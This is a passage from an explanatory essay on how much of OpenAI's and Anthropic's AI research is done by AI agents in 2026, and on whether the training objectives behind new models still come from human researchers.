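By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, not results. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The agents' output had grown since January in every type of work OpenAI categorised, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

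Choosing a training objective presumably counts as design, the category for research ideas and engineering specifications. OpenAI doesn't mention loss functions or say how much of the design work concerns objectives.

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

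By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions training objectives.

Even if we knew that the automation level was high, we wouldn't know where a loss came from. If a researcher asks Claude to tune ten published losses and pick the best, Claude may lead the task, but people wrote all ten formulas. The share of code written by AI is no better a guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, but a new preference loss can take a single line. Anthropic's August study of automated researchers is more relevant. The agents in it mostly combined existing losses with new data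 or switched to another type of training.

We can infer little from closed developers' silence about which losses they use. A company whose agents had found a better loss would have a commercial reason to keep it secret, while one still using plain DPO would have little reason to announce it. Expert-designed objectives dominate in the open reports, but those reports mostly don't cover the models developed with the most compute and the most automated research.
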